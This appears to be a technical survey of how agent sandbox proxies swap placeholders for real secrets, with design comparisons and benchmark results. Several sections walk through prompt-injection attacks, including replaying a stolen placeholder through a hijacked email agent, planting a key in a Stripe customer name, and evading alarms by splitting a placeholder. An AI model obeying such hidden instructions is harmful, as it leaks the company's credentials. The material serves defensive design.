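The proxy should also avoid searching the secrets it has just inserted. zerobox and agentkernel replace placeholders one after another in the same text, so each later search includes the secrets already inserted. Their placeholders are long and random, which makes a false match practically impossible. With a hand-written placeholder such as `demo`, the same method could alter an inserted password that contained that word. keyclaw works from left to right, copies each secret into the output and continues after the original placeholder, so it never searches the secret.

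## Guessing, copying and replaying a placeholder

Suppose the payments company runs a second agent behind the same proxy. This agent answers customers' emails, so it reads text from strangers, and it has no Stripe key. An attacker who hijacks it with a prompt injection can make it send any string to the proxy. If the attacker knows the payments agent's Stripe placeholder, they may be able to issue refunds, depending on how the proxy decides who may use the key.

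### Identifiers and credentials

Some proxies identify the calling agent before choosing a secret. OneCLI's *how it works* describes a credential gateway where each agent identifies itself with an access token in the `Proxy-Authorization` header. The gateway considers only the credentials the company has granted to that agent, and picks one by host and path. The email agent has no grant for Stripe, so it gets no Stripe key, whatever placeholder it sends. In a design like this, a placeholder is at most an identifier, like a username, and the company could safely publish it.

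The vault that Kenney and colleagues tested also uses identifiers. Code in the sandbox receives the names of its connectors, each a stored link to one service. The researchers granted each sandbox a single connector. None of their 16 probes tried to use another agent's connector, so the experiments don't show whether the vault would refuse the request.

A proxy can also identify the caller by the connection. If each sandbox has its own proxy or its own table, a placeholder sent by the email agent is never looked up in the table that holds the Stripe key. OpenShell requires names to be unique only within a sandbox, so the same reference can stand for different secrets in different sandboxes.

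In other systems, anyone who can reach the proxy and has the placeholder can use the secret, so the placeholder is itself a credential, although it works only at the proxy. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents such a system for an agent called Hermes. On Linux, other containers on the machine's default Docker network can reach the proxy, but they can't use the company's keys without a valid placeholder. To protect the placeholders, Hermes's `status` command shows only the beginning and end of each one unless the developer asks for more, and only the owner's account can read the file that links them to secrets.

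A placeholder needs to be hard to guess only when it is a credential. Anyone could work out `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY` from the variable's name, which is harmless if the placeholder is just an identifier but would let them use it if it were a credential.

### How much randomness is enough

A placeholder with $b$ random bits takes about $2^{b-1}$ guesses on average to find. The email agent would have to send each guess through the proxy and check Stripe's reply, because Stripe accepts the request only if the proxy has replaced the guess with the real key. The times below assume a million guesses per second, far more than Stripe would allow.

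| Placeholder | Random bits | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hexadecimal characters, as in zerobox | 256 | $2\times10^{63}$ years |
| Surrogate for a classic GitHub token, with 30 random letters and digits | 179 | $10^{40}$ years |
| 16 random hexadecimal characters | 64 | 290,000 years |
| 8 random hexadecimal characters | 32 | 36 minutes |
| Named reference | 0 | A few attempts |
| Surrogate filled with zeros | 0 | One attempt |

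The difference between 179 and 256 bits doesn't matter in practice, so a developer doesn't lose security by choosing a key-shaped surrogate over a longer random handle.

fnox lets a developer set the placeholder to `ghp_000…` if a library checks the format, and otherwise generates a new one for each session. A placeholder of zeros is acceptable if only one agent can reach the proxy. If several agents share a proxy that checks only the placeholder, each of them can guess the zeros on the first attempt.

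### Placeholders computed from the secret

If a program computes the placeholder from the secret, an attacker who holds the placeholder may be able to recover the secret itself. The attacker doesn't need access to the proxy to do this, so it is a danger even when the placeholder is only an identifier.

keyclaw 0.2.1 computes its placeholders this way. Its function `make_id` applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the secret and keeps the first 64 bits, which become the placeholder's 16 hexadecimal digits. The characters before them, up to five, come from the start of the secret.

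SHA-256 uses no key, so anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the digits in the placeholder. The model's provider, or anyone who can read its logs, can test guesses on their own computers, where no service limits or records the attempts. zerobox uses random placeholders "to prevent offline brute-forcing", according to a comment in its code.

Suppose an engineer has left the database password `r4kp27vmz9` in a settings file, and keyclaw replaces it before the file reaches the model's provider. The password consists of ten lower-case letters and digits, so there are

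$$36^{10} \approx 3.7\times10^{15}$$

possibilities. A good graphics card can test about ten billion a second, which would take 4.2 days for the full set. But keyclaw's placeholder begins with `{{KEYCLAW_SECRET_r4kp2_`, which reveals half the password. Only $36^5$ possibilities remain, or about 60 million, and the card can test them all in six milliseconds. The chance that a wrong guess also matches the 64 bits is about 1 in 300 billion, so the attacker can be confident of the answer.

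The same method fails against a classic GitHub token. The five visible characters are `ghp_` and one random character, which leaves 29 unknown characters and about $9.5\times10^{51}$ possible tokens. Testing them all would take roughly $10^{34}$ years. Even a complete search wouldn't identify the token, because about $5\times10^{32}$ candidates would match the same 64 bits.

A hash-derived placeholder is therefore harmless for a long random key but dangerous for a memorable password. KeyClaw probably handles both, since its *Threat Model* lists the contents of `.env` files among the things the tool protects, and these often include database passwords. The document lists the secret's exact length as a possible leak, but it doesn't mention the hash or the five visible characters.

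A keyed hash solves the problem. The proxy draws a random key $k$, keeps it private and computes the placeholder from the secret $v$ with HMAC:

$$z = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, v)$$

UT Austin's *105 protecting secrets slides* explain that an attacker can recompute a plain hash but needs the key to recompute a keyed one. The attacker may still guess `r4kp27vmz9`, but can't check the guess against the placeholder without $k$. If $k$ has 256 random bits, guessing it is infeasible. The program must also stop printing the first five characters, because HMAC doesn't hide text printed beside the placeholder. If someone steals $k$, the placeholder becomes as weak as one made with a plain hash.

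With this method, the proxy still needs a table that maps placeholders to secrets, because HMAC can't be reversed. The placeholder also changes whenever the company rotates the secret. If the proxy instead applies HMAC to the sandbox's identifier and the variable's name, the placeholder contains no information about the secret and stays the same when the secret is rotated. The proxy can also recompute the same placeholder after a restart.

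KeyClaw has since changed its format. According to its *AGENTS.md*, new placeholders such as `{{KEYCLAW_OPAQUE_<id>}}` no longer include the start of the secret. KeyClaw's documentation also describes them as stable within a session but not across restarts. A plain hash of the secret would be the same after a restart, so the new identifiers are probably random or keyed, although neither document explains how the program makes them.

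### The replay objection

A long random placeholder is no harder to copy than a short one. When OneCLI's developers presented an early version that swapped placeholders for real keys, one critic asked what would stop a malicious agent from using a placeholder stolen from a legitimate agent. The gateway would receive a valid placeholder and attach the real key.

The attack could work as follows with the company's two agents. The attacker opens a GitHub issue with a hidden instruction, and the payments agent replies with its Stripe placeholder. The attacker then emails customer support the placeholder and an instruction to request a refund with it. If the proxy checks only the placeholder and the host, the email agent's request to `api.stripe.com` goes through with the payments agent's key.

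A stolen placeholder is still less useful to a thief than a stolen Stripe key, because a real key works from any computer. When Kenney and colleagues rated their own vault, they lowered the score for replaying long-lived tokens from 20 to 8.

#### A proxy that outsiders can't reach

One reply to the critic was that the placeholder is useless outside the local network. Nous Research makes the same argument for Hermes. On macOS and Windows the proxy listens only on the machine itself, and on Linux it listens on Docker's internal network, so another computer in the office can't use a leaked placeholder.

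This stops a thief who has only the string, but not the attack through the email agent, because the attacker can email that agent and it is already on the network. Another participant in the discussion accepted the local-network argument but added that the company must then control which agents can join. Even that isn't enough if an approved agent reads messages from strangers.

#### A password for the proxy

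nono, another sandbox for agents, requires a second string. At the start of each session it draws 32 random bytes, writes them as 64 hexadecimal characters and passes them to the agent's process in the variable `NONO_PROXY_TOKEN`. Every request to the proxy must include this session token, so that other programs on the machine can't use the proxy. Ordinary clients such as `curl` can send it as the password in a Basic `Proxy-Authorization` header, with any username.

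nono compares the tokens in constant time, which means that the comparison takes equally long wherever the first wrong character is. A comparison that stopped at the first mistake would take slightly longer for each correct character. An attacker who could measure that difference could find the token one character at a time, in at most $64\times16 = 1{,}024$ guesses.

The session token makes a readable or all-zero placeholder much safer, because an attacker who knows the placeholder also needs the token. It also helps when someone finds a placeholder in a log or a GitHub issue. The token is less likely to be there too, because a client has to send it only to the proxy, while the placeholder goes wherever the agent's API requests and generated code go.

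However, the critic had anticipated this reply and pointed out that if the agent can read its proxy token, it can reveal that too. An agent that prints its whole environment reveals both the token and the placeholder. OpenClaw gives each command that the agent runs a random proxy password, but its *Shared secret store and egress proxy* acknowledges that a process able to read the password in the agent's environment can also read the placeholders there.

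#### Tying the placeholder to its holder

A password stops one agent from replaying another's placeholder only if the proxy also checks which secrets the password's holder may use. Otherwise, the email agent can send the stolen Stripe placeholder with its own valid password, and the proxy will accept it.

OpenClaw makes this second check. It keeps a separate list of placeholders and allowed hosts for each command, and after checking the password it looks for the placeholder in that command's list. If the placeholder isn't there, OpenClaw refuses the request, even if the placeholder is valid elsewhere. Grants give OneCLI's current gateway the same protection. In both systems, a thief can't use the Stripe key from another process with the placeholder alone, but also needs the payments agent's proxy credential.

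The critic proposed keeping that credential away from the agent too. A sidecar, a small program that runs beside the agent but outside its control, would hold a private key and identify the agent to the gateway through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. The agent could then print everything it could read without revealing the private key. Fly.io's gateway for Sprites, which uses platform identities, works on a similar principle.

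Each sidecar must accept requests only from its own agent. If the email agent could connect to the payments agent's sidecar, it would get the payments agent's identity and the attack would work again.

#### Expiry

Some placeholders stop working before anyone notices they were stolen. OpenClaw withdraws a command's access when the command finishes, fails or times out, and closes any open connections. A background command keeps its access until it stops. KeyClaw keeps its table entries for an hour by default.

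Hermes, by contrast, keeps the same placeholders until a developer runs its setup command with `--rotate-tokens`. Changing them more often would interrupt work, because running sandboxes have the old placeholders and must restart to get new ones.

Expiry helps most when someone finds a copy later in a log or an old GitHub issue. It does little against the attack through the email agent, which might take less than a minute from the first message to the refund.

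### Copied sealed secrets

Sealing protects the Stripe key and its rules, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the sealed string. A proxy that opened any valid sealed secret would inject the key for whoever sent the string, so the replay objection applies in full.

Tokenizer therefore also requires the password whose fingerprint is inside the seal. This protects the Stripe key from the email agent only if the two agents have different passwords. If a company used one password for all its records, either agent could use a sealed secret copied from the other.

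The password must also be hard to guess. The manual's example is `trustno1`, which an attacker might try early. Someone with only the sealed string can't test guesses offline, because the fingerprint is encrypted too, but they could send guesses to Tokenizer one by one. A random 32-byte password makes guessing impractical. Anyone who copies both the password and the sealed string can use them if they can reach Tokenizer.

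OpenClaw combines encryption with a list. Its placeholders contain the encrypted secret, and OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* explains that OpenClaw refuses any placeholder it doesn't recognise. The encryption shows that OpenClaw made the placeholder, but not who is sending it, so the proxy checks the command's own list before decrypting it. Once the command exits, a copied placeholder and password no longer work, even together. The drawback is that OpenClaw has to keep the kind of table that Tokenizer avoids.

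## Placeholders that end up in the wrong place

Most stray placeholders result from accidents rather than theft. The payments agent might paste one into a script, a logging library might upload one with an error report, or a connection might bypass the proxy's search for placeholders. The real secret usually stays safe. The danger is greatest when a placeholder reaches an allowed host in the wrong part of a request, because the proxy may then insert the real secret where somebody can read it.

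### The Discord bot

In spring 2026 a developer ran OpenClaw in OpenShell and connected it to the chat service Discord. A Discord bot keeps a WebSocket connection open to a server called the gateway. According to Discord, the bot opens the session with an Identify message, and Discord answers with a Ready message if this succeeds. The bot's token is in a field of the Identify message, not in a header.

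NemoClaw's ready-made policy configured the proxy not to decrypt traffic to the gateway, because long-lived connections needed to pass through untouched. Discord therefore received `openshell:resolve:env:DISCORD_BOT_TOKEN` instead of the real token and closed the connection with code 4004 (authentication failed). OpenShell normally blocks placeholders it can't resolve, but it couldn't detect this one because the traffic was encrypted.

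Code 4004 could also have meant a bad token or a fault in the bot's setup. To check, the developer wrote the real token into OpenClaw's configuration file and changed nothing else. The bot connected, so the token and the network policy were fine, and the missing substitution was the cause.

The developer suggested three fixes. The proxy could decrypt the connection and replace the token inside the Identify message, a service in the sandbox could exchange placeholders for secrets on request, or OpenShell could put the real token in the environment variable. Only the first keeps the real token from the agent. ericksoa's change implemented that fix in May, and NemoClaw v0.0.40 included WebSocket substitution soon afterwards.

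A developer has to turn the feature on for each endpoint, and a sample profile from NVIDIA leaves it off. The proxy passes WebSocket messages through unchanged when the feature is off, so a bot with a similar login would presumably fail in the same way. Once the feature is on, the proxy doesn't forward a text message if it can't resolve the placeholder in it. It never rewrites binary messages.

### A clue or a puzzle

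The readable reference made this fault easier to diagnose, because anyone reading the configuration file could see that it contained an instruction for OpenShell instead of a Discord token.

A key-shaped surrogate would also have produced code 4004, but the file would have appeared to contain an ordinary token. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the token had expired, create a new one at Discord and store it with the proxy. The surrogate in the sandbox would stay the same, so the connection would fail again. Any other program that used the old token would also stop working.

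The kind of placeholder also matters when a script leaves the sandbox. Suppose the payments agent writes a script that lists failed charges, and a colleague runs it on a laptop with no proxy. If the script reads `STRIPE_API_KEY` from the environment, it uses the colleague's own key and works. If the agent pasted the placeholder into the script, Stripe rejects the request. The colleague can see what to replace if the placeholder is a named reference, but a surrogate looks like a real key that Stripe has revoked.

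A random handle falls between the two. If the colleague searched the web for its prefix, they would find the product, but not the secret the handle stood for.

eryx tries to prevent such strays by removing placeholders from a program's printed output and from its files. This keeps them out of logs and commits. It could also break a tool that has to save its placeholder in a settings file and read it back later.

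### What sets off a secret scanner

VirtusLab, a software company, points out that an agent can't commit a real secret it never had. It can still commit the placeholder, which a secret scanner may then report as a leaked key.

Scanners generally start with a pattern, such as `ghp_` followed by 36 letters and digits. Some then verify a checksum, ask the service whether the key works, or measure how random the characters look. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the string taken up by the character $i$, the entropy in bits per character is

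$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A string that repeats one character scores zero, and a string with many different characters scores high.

| String | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| A row of zeros | 0 |
| 64 random hexadecimal characters | About 3.8 |
| `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN` | 4.2 |
| 30 random letters and digits | About 4.5 |

The readable reference scores higher on entropy than the random hexadecimal string because it uses more than 16 different characters. Entropy alone is therefore a poor test, and a scanner also needs to look for a pattern or a nearby word such as "token". This makes the key-shaped surrogate the most likely to cause an alarm, since it matches the pattern the scanner was built to find. Filling it with zeros would get it past an entropy test, but anyone could then guess the placeholder. A deliberately wrong checksum helps only with scanners that compute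 the checksum.

A false alarm can stop the agent's work, because GitHub can refuse a push that contains a recognised token. Later, an engineer who is tired of false alarms may tell the scanner to ignore them. An exception for everything that starts with `ghp_` would make the scanner miss real GitHub tokens too. An exception for `ZEROBOX_SECRET_` is much safer, because no real key starts that way.

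### Requests to a host that isn't allowed

All the proxies below withhold the real secret when they can read the request but its destination isn't on the secret's list of allowed hosts. They differ in what they do with the rest of the request.

| System | Response to a placeholder in a header |
|---|---|
| Novita | Forwards the request with the placeholder in it |
| Deno | Withholds the secret, and blocks the request only if the developer has restricted network access |
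| Gondolin | Blocks the request |
| OpenShell | Returns HTTP 403 with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch` |
| dvergr | Raises an error in the agent's program and sends nothing |
| microsandbox | Blocks the request, stops the sandbox or forwards the placeholder, as the developer chooses |

#### Forwarding the placeholder

Novita, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, forwards a misplaced placeholder unchanged because the destination can't use it. The placeholder is `novita_secret_` plus random hexadecimal characters, so the recipient learns that the sender uses Novita and little else. A placeholder with a readable name would also reveal what secret the agent has.

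Deno similarly lets a sandbox contact any host until the developer supplies a list of allowed hosts. Forwarding never interrupts legitimate work, such as sending an error report that happens to quote a header.

The policy fails when the request also contains something more valuable than the placeholder. A hidden instruction might tell the payments agent to send its Stripe key and a list of customers to an attacker's server. The attacker would get only a placeholder for the key, but would get the real customer list. The proxy would forward the request even though a placeholder sent to the wrong server is a strong sign that something is wrong.

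#### Rejecting the request

Like OpenAI, OpenShell checks separately whether a program may contact a host and whether the secret may be sent there. In an example from NVIDIA, the network policy allows `uploads.example.com`, but a request to that host containing the GitHub placeholder gets the 403 error.

The HTTP 500 error in NVIDIA's earlier documentation was meant to keep credentials out of server logs and error messages. A placeholder doesn't work as a credential on those servers, so in OpenShell this safeguard mainly protects the variable's name.

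The change from 500 to 403 for a wrong destination is a practical improvement because many client libraries treat a 500 as a temporary failure and retry the request. A 403 signals that retrying won't help.

Rejection can block legitimate requests that happen to contain a placeholder, such as the trace upload in microsandbox's example. A more common case is an agent's conversation with its model. If the payments agent prints `GITHUB_TOKEN` once, every later request to the model's provider contains the placeholder. A proxy that searched whole requests and blocked every placeholder bound for a host other than GitHub would cut the agent off from its model for the rest of the session. OpenShell largely avoids this because it searches request bodies only when a developer has enabled that.

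#### Leaving out the header

E2B, another company that rents out sandboxes for agents' code, keeps the reference out of the sandbox. The developer puts it in a network rule for a particular host, and the proxy writes the header. An agent therefore can't send the reference to the wrong place, but the proxy may still fail to find the secret if someone has misspelled its name or deleted it, or if the secret store is down.

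In that case, E2B forwards the request without the header. It never forwards the reference, and it removes any header of the same name that the agent's code supplied. Requests that need no secret therefore continue to work while the store is down.

E2B warns that the only symptom may be a 401 or 403 error from the service. GitHub may not return either one, because it answers many requests for public data without a token and reports private repositories as not found. If E2B dropped the header, the payments agent might act as if the company's repository didn't exist. An error from the proxy would be harder to misunderstand.

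#### Letting the developer choose

microsandbox argues that no single response suits every case. Its trace upload should go through with the placeholders unchanged, while a request that takes the OpenAI key's placeholder to an unknown domain should stop at the proxy. In a third example, the company is building software for release, and an installation script tries to send the token for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, to an unknown host. Blocking the request protects the token, but the script may already have altered the software. microsandbox's recommendation is to shut down the sandbox, because nobody can trust what it has built.

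The source code of microsandbox's networking library, version 0.5.0, has settings for all of these. A developer can block silently, block and write a warning, block and terminate the sandbox, or name hosts that may receive placeholders without substitution. One test covers the conversation problem by setting up a token that is valid only at `api.github.com` and letting its placeholder pass to `api.anthropic.com`.

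However, each setting holds only one kind of response. Another test sets termination as the response and then adds a host that may receive placeholders, which removes the termination. A developer who wants traces to pass and thefts to end the session can't put both into the same setting, and may not notice that the second line has cancelled the first.

The proxy must also verify that a request is going to the host it names. In a microsandbox test, a program in the sandbox tells `curl` to connect to a different machine under the name of an allowed host. Microsandbox refuses the request because the sandbox never got that machine's address from looking up the name. Without this check, an attacker could collect real secrets by having requests sent to their own server under Stripe's name.

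### The right host and the wrong field

Limiting the secret to allowed hosts doesn't help if one of those hosts will show it to somebody. In the Deno Sandbox discussion that johnspurlock started, ptx gave the example of a customer whose name is the placeholder.

For the payments agent, the attack would take two requests to `api.stripe.com`. A hidden instruction makes the agent create a customer and put the Stripe placeholder in the `name` field. If the proxy replaces the placeholder anywhere in the request, Stripe stores the real key as the customer's name. The agent then requests the customer's record and reads the key in the reply. Another participant, mananaysiempre, noted that the second request may be unnecessary because some services repeat a bad value in an error message such as "no such user".

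A proxy can search replies for the real key and replace it with the placeholder, and Novita attempts this for supported formats. ptx expected an attacker to look for a service that returns the value in a disguised but reversible form. The secret may also not return through the proxy. If the false customer has the attacker's email address, Stripe can send an invoice there with the key printed as the customer's name.

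The Deno developer lucacasonato answered that Deno replaces placeholders only in headers. The customer's name is in the request body, so Stripe would store the placeholder instead of the real secret. Novita and Gondolin also don't replace placeholders in the body. According to BoxLite's *secrets and security*, its proxy does, so a developer using BoxLite would need some other protection against this attack.

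microsandbox leaves bodies alone by default, but its tests show what happens when a developer turns body substitution on. A plain-text body with the placeholder between the words `prefix` and `suffix` arrives as `prefix-real-secret-suffix`. In another test, the proxy finds the placeholder between two blocks of filler text of 1 MiB each. The setting covers the body as a whole and takes no account of fields.

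#### When the model's provider is the allowed host

The key for the agent's own model needs particular care, because the host allowed to receive it also receives everything the agent reads. In the same discussion, a user called its-summertime gave the command `echo $API_KEY` as an example of the problem.

1. The model asks to run the command, and the sandbox prints the placeholder.
2. The agent program adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript to the provider.
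3. The request is going to an allowed host, so a proxy that substitutes in bodies replaces the placeholder in the transcript with the real key.
4. The model reads the real key and can repeat it in its answer, which goes back into the sandbox.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, replied that the proxy would release the key only to the configured host. That doesn't prevent the leak, as its-summertime pointed out, because the configured host here runs the model. Filtering the reply is also weak protection, because the model could split the key across two answers, and neither half would match the string the proxy searches for.

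Deno substitutes secrets only in headers, which stops the leak at step 3. OpenShell leaves body substitution off unless a developer enables it for an endpoint. Enabling it for the model provider's endpoint would apparently create the same leak, so developers should enable it only for endpoints that need a secret in the body.

### Varlock's named fields

Some services need a secret in the request body. An OAuth token exchange, for example, often carries the client's secret in a form field called `client_secret`. A proxy that never changed request bodies couldn't handle this, and one that replaced every occurrence of the placeholder would be open to the customer-name attack.

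In Varlock, the developer names the places where the real value may go. The option `substituteIn=[header:authorization]` permits only the Authorization header, and `body:client_secret` permits only that field of the body. Varlock rejects a rule that permits the body without naming a field. Its example of the danger is an email service on an allowed host. If the agent writes a message with the placeholder in its text, the recipient gets the real key.

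Suppose the company limits its Stripe key to the Authorization header. When the agent creates the false customer, Varlock inserts the key in the header but leaves the placeholder in the customer's name. It also records a `skipped-placeholder` event with the secret's name and the part of the request that contained the placeholder. Varlock still lets the request through because agents often quote their own variables in the transcript, as in the `echo` example, and blocking those requests would stop legitimate work.

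dvergr makes the opposite choice. Each secret has a list of permitted locations, and a placeholder anywhere else causes an error, a rule that dvergr sums up as "never strip-and-send". The false customer would never reach Stripe. But the agent also couldn't file a GitHub issue that quoted its placeholder in the text, even to report a fault in the sandbox.

#### One substitution per target

Varlock also limits each named place to one substitution. If the placeholder appears there twice, Varlock can't distinguish the real use from an attempt to steal the secret, so it returns a 403 error with the secret's name, the location and advice on changing the rule.

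The count matters most under the default, `header`, which covers all headers together. An agent that puts the placeholder in both Authorization and a custom header gets an error. But the count doesn't stop an agent that leaves Authorization empty and puts the only copy in the custom header. Varlock would insert the key there. Stripe would probably reject the request, but some services log custom headers or pass them to other companies.

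Varlock reduces this risk by not substituting secrets into headers that servers commonly log or forward, including `User-Agent`, `Referer` and `Cookie`, unless the developer names them. Naming the exact header, as in `header:authorization`, is a better defence because a placeholder copied into any other header is left as it is.

In a request body, Varlock replaces every copy of the placeholder once it has found the permitted field. It can't skip a second copy elsewhere in the body, so it blocks the request. For formats that Varlock can't divide into fields, such as XML, the setting `body:*` permits the placeholder anywhere, which means the secret can again end up in the wrong place. Varlock advises limiting such a rule to a particular path and method, and never using it where the service repeats or stores what it receives.

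Even in the right field, the real value can contain characters that alter the request. A slash or question mark could change the meaning of a web address, and a line break could start a new header. Varlock refuses the request if a secret in the path would change the address's meaning, and E2B leaves out a header whose value contains a forbidden character. It is easy to paste a key with a line break at the end, and with E2B this mistake would look like a login failure.

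### Stray placeholders as alarms

Security teams sometimes plant false credentials, called honeytokens or canary tokens, and wait for a thief to use one. A placeholder can serve a similar purpose, but only if the company detects it at the proxy or by searching logs and repositories. If a thief tries the placeholder for a Stripe key at Stripe, Stripe rejects it as an unknown key and has no reason to tell the company.

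The proxy needs to separate accidents from attacks. Suppose the payments agent prints its environment once and then calls its model 200 more times, resending the transcript with the placeholders in it each time. Varlock records a skipped placeholder for each request that contains one, so a single command could produce 200 events for every secret. An alarm that ignored the transcripts sent to the model's provider would go off less often. A placeholder in the body of a request to an unfamiliar host, or in the name of a Stripe customer, deserves more attention.

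The best alarm is a placeholder that no working program ever sends. Varlock's placeholder for a signing secret already fits this description. A company could also add a decoy variable with an attractive name, such as `STRIPE_ADMIN_KEY`, that has no allowed hosts and that no program uses. An agent that just lists its environment variables would still copy the decoy into the transcript, so the exception for the model's provider would have to cover the decoy too.

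A placeholder used as an alarm must be hard to guess, or outsiders can set it off. An attacker who knows microsandbox's naming scheme could write `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY` in a GitHub issue. The payments agent reads the issue, and its next trace upload contains the string. If the company has chosen to terminate the sandbox whenever a placeholder goes to an unlisted host, that upload shuts down the agent. A random handle prevents this until the handle leaks.

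The string should also be different in every session, so that a copy in an old log can be traced to one run of one agent. A fixed prefix followed by a long random part meets both requirements and, unlike a placeholder that looks like a real key, won't look like a real leak.

The alarm itself must not leak secrets. Gondolin lets developers add code that inspects each request, but warns that this code may run after substitution. An alarm that logged the suspicious request's headers could therefore expose the real Stripe key. By contrast, OpenShell's security finding omits even the URL's query string, so an engineer has to work out which secret was involved from the destination and the time.

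dvergr's developers plan a further alarm, for a request that takes the real value of a secret to the wrong host. That would indicate a more serious failure, because an agent that holds only placeholders should have no real value to send.

A careful attacker can evade any alarm of this kind by hiding an instruction for the agent to reverse the placeholder or send it in two halves. The proxy's search will then find nothing.

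## How well models work with each kind of placeholder

The language model also reads placeholders, though it often doesn't have to write them. To fetch last night's failed charges, the payments agent can write a command that contains `$STRIPE_API_KEY`, and the shell replaces the variable with the placeholder. But the model sees the placeholder if the agent prints its environment or opens a configuration file that contains it. The model may then have to write the placeholder out, for example in a settings file or for a tool that can't read environment variables.

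The model may mistake the placeholder for an unfilled blank and stop to ask for a key. It may try to repair the string by removing brackets or inventing a more plausible key. It may miscopy a character, so the proxy no longer recognises the placeholder.

### How SlotGuard rewrites a transcript

Xia and Park's *SlotGuard* compares several kinds of placeholder on the same tasks. Unlike the proxies described so far, their program, also called SlotGuard, normally runs inside the agent's own software, where the tools have the real values. It hides those values from the company that runs the model and restores them before the model's commands run. If a command needs a secret, the model has to write the placeholder correctly.

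SlotGuard protects secrets and also private details such as file paths, host names and email addresses. It works in five steps:

1. Fixed rules search prompts, commands and tool results for sensitive text. A small local model can suggest more, but SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if the exact text appears in the input.
2. SlotGuard replaces private details with labelled slots. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows the folder and the file type.
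3. It replaces each secret with a key-shaped surrogate.
4. It records links between a protected value and any fragments or variations of it that appear later in the session.
5. When the model requests a command, SlotGuard looks up the placeholders, checks that they are valid for that use and restores the real values. It treats an unknown key-shaped string as ordinary text.

In an agent's logs, Xia and Park found an example that favors surrogates. A list of running programs included the setting `AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-<raw-key>}"`, where `<raw-key>` stands for a real key that the shell uses if the variable is empty. If a redaction tool replaced that key with `API_KEY`, the model might conclude that nobody had supplied one. With a surrogate, the command would still look complete.

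### Results on 200 tasks

Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 tasks under four conditions. In the raw condition, the models saw the real values. Generic redaction replaced each value with a bare word such as `PATH` or `API_KEY`. Typed placeholders, based on a tool called VibeGuard, contained a category and a hash, as in `__vg_API_KEY_<hash>__`, which software could convert back to the real value. The last condition used the full SlotGuard system. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

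| Model | Raw | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 38.5 | 89.5 |
| gpt-5.4 | 100 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5 | 2.5 | 31.5 | 93.5 |

Generic redaction probably failed because it replaces every path with `PATH`, so the software can't identify which file the model's output refers to, even if the model interpreted the task correctly.

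The gap between typed placeholders and SlotGuard doesn't show that models prefer key-shaped strings, because SlotGuard also keeps part of each file path. A typed placeholder such as `__vg_PATH_<hash>__` hides the folder and the file type.

Better handling of paths could explain most of SlotGuard's 51 to 79 percentage point lead over typed placeholders on the 200 tasks. In a second test, Xia and Park placed each of 40 file references from TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, under four different root folders. The model had to select the right file in each of the resulting 160 items. None of the items involved a secret, yet SlotGuard still beat typed placeholders by 53 to 63 points, depending on the model.

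Kimi-K2.6 averaged 26.2 seconds per task with typed placeholders and 5.8 seconds with SlotGuard, but the other three models were faster with typed placeholders. These times include failed requests that the software retried.

### The closest test of key shape

A smaller experiment tested the effect of removing parts of SlotGuard one at a time. It used 12 tasks and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a very small model by current standards. The table converts *SlotGuard*'s percentages into numbers of tasks. "Ready to execute" is a separate measure of whether the model's output could run.

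| Condition | Tasks completed | Ready to execute |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 12 | 12 |
| Generic redaction | 2 | 0 |
| Typed placeholders | 8 | 4 |
| SlotGuard without surrogates | 6 | 8 |
| SlotGuard without partial paths | 6 | 0 |
| Full SlotGuard | 10 | 8 |

The model completed 83.3% of the tasks with surrogates and 50% without them. This comes closest to a direct test of whether key shape matters, but the difference is only four tasks. Even if no other task's outcome changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

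Two other results weaken the evidence. Surrogates did not change the number of outputs ready to execute, and SlotGuard without surrogates completed fewer tasks than the simpler typed placeholders, which is hard to explain if each part of SlotGuard helps independently. A placeholder shaped like a real key may help a model, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

### Shape and leakage

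Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in 200 simulated sessions and measured how many the provider could read or reconstruct.

| Method | Credentials exposed | Replacements that name the type of secret |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | Not applicable |
| Typed placeholders | 23.5% | 100% |
| Surrogates alone | 23.5% | 0% |
| Surrogates with linked fragments | 0% | 0% |

The 23.5% is 200 credentials, all of which were split across the transcript. Neither method detected the separate pieces, so the provider could reassemble them. SlotGuard protected these credentials because it tracked related pieces. The shape of the placeholder had no effect on leakage.

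These leaks happen because SlotGuard has to find real secrets in text and can miss some. If the payments agent only ever receives placeholders, its transcript contains no real Stripe key to leak.

Surrogates removed the explicit type labels, but the benefit is small because a reader can still recognise a Slack token from `xoxb-` or a GitHub token from `ghp_`, and the variable's name often appears beside the value.

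### Labels, realistic values and meaningful names

Other studies also find that redaction has drawbacks, but they don't isolate the effect of key shape. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) replaced sensitive values with numbered labels in configuration files and code containing secrets. A small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, answered 50 prompts with and without the labels, then judged its own answers. It preferred the answer to the original prompt 80% of the time. The comparison didn't include surrogates, so it can't show whether they would have done better than labels. It also doesn't show that the less preferred answers would have failed.

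*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared realistic surrogates with labels such as `[PERSON]`, mostly for personal data. It measured how similar each altered question was to the original using BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. The surrogates scored 94.85% and the labels 81.59%. However, a fake name resembles a real name more than a label does, and the study did not score the answers, so the result doesn't show that an agent would complete more tasks with a fake Stripe key than with `openshell:resolve:env:STRIPE_API_KEY`.

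Some evidence also favours readable names. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends replacing arbitrary identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers. Anthropic found that this made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks and less likely to invent answers, though it published no figures.

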